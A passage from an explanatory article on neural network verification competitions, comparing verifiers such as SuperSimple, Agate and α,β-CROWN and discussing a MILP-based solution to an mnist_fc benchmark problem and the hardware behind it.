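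SuperSimple, which does not branch, gives a rough idea of how much branching adds. It first searches for a counterexample by attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if they fail. It produced 544 proofs, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN. Agate, which branches but uses only interval bounds, produced 254. Neither comparison isolates the effect of one component, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU, Agate was an early prototype, and both attempted fewer benchmarks than the winner. Even so, the counts suggest that neither branching nor CROWN bounds alone would be enough to match the best tools.

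### The digit problem that a MILP solved first

The competition results do not mean that specialised branching beats a MILP on every network. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues took less than five minutes to solve a problem from the competition's mnist_fc benchmark that the competing complete verifiers had failed to solve. The networks in this benchmark have at most 1,536 ReLUs, so solving MILPs for individual neurons is still practical.

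Hardware accounts for part of this success. Zhao and colleagues used 512 processor threads to compute the bounds, while the largest machine in the 2025 and 2026 competitions has 64 virtual processors. Their result shows that tight hidden bounds can settle a problem on which the competition's verifiers had failed, but it does not show that a MILP would outperform those verifiers on equal hardware. Wang and colleagues also found that bounds from MILPs are worth computing on small, fully connected networks.

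Other verifiers may have solved the problem since then. The 2026 competition's rankings don't show whether any have, because it no longer scored mnist_fc as a separate benchmark. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, used some mnist_fc problems as starting points. It rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons, which makes the problem harder for verifiers, but keeps the function and the property the same.
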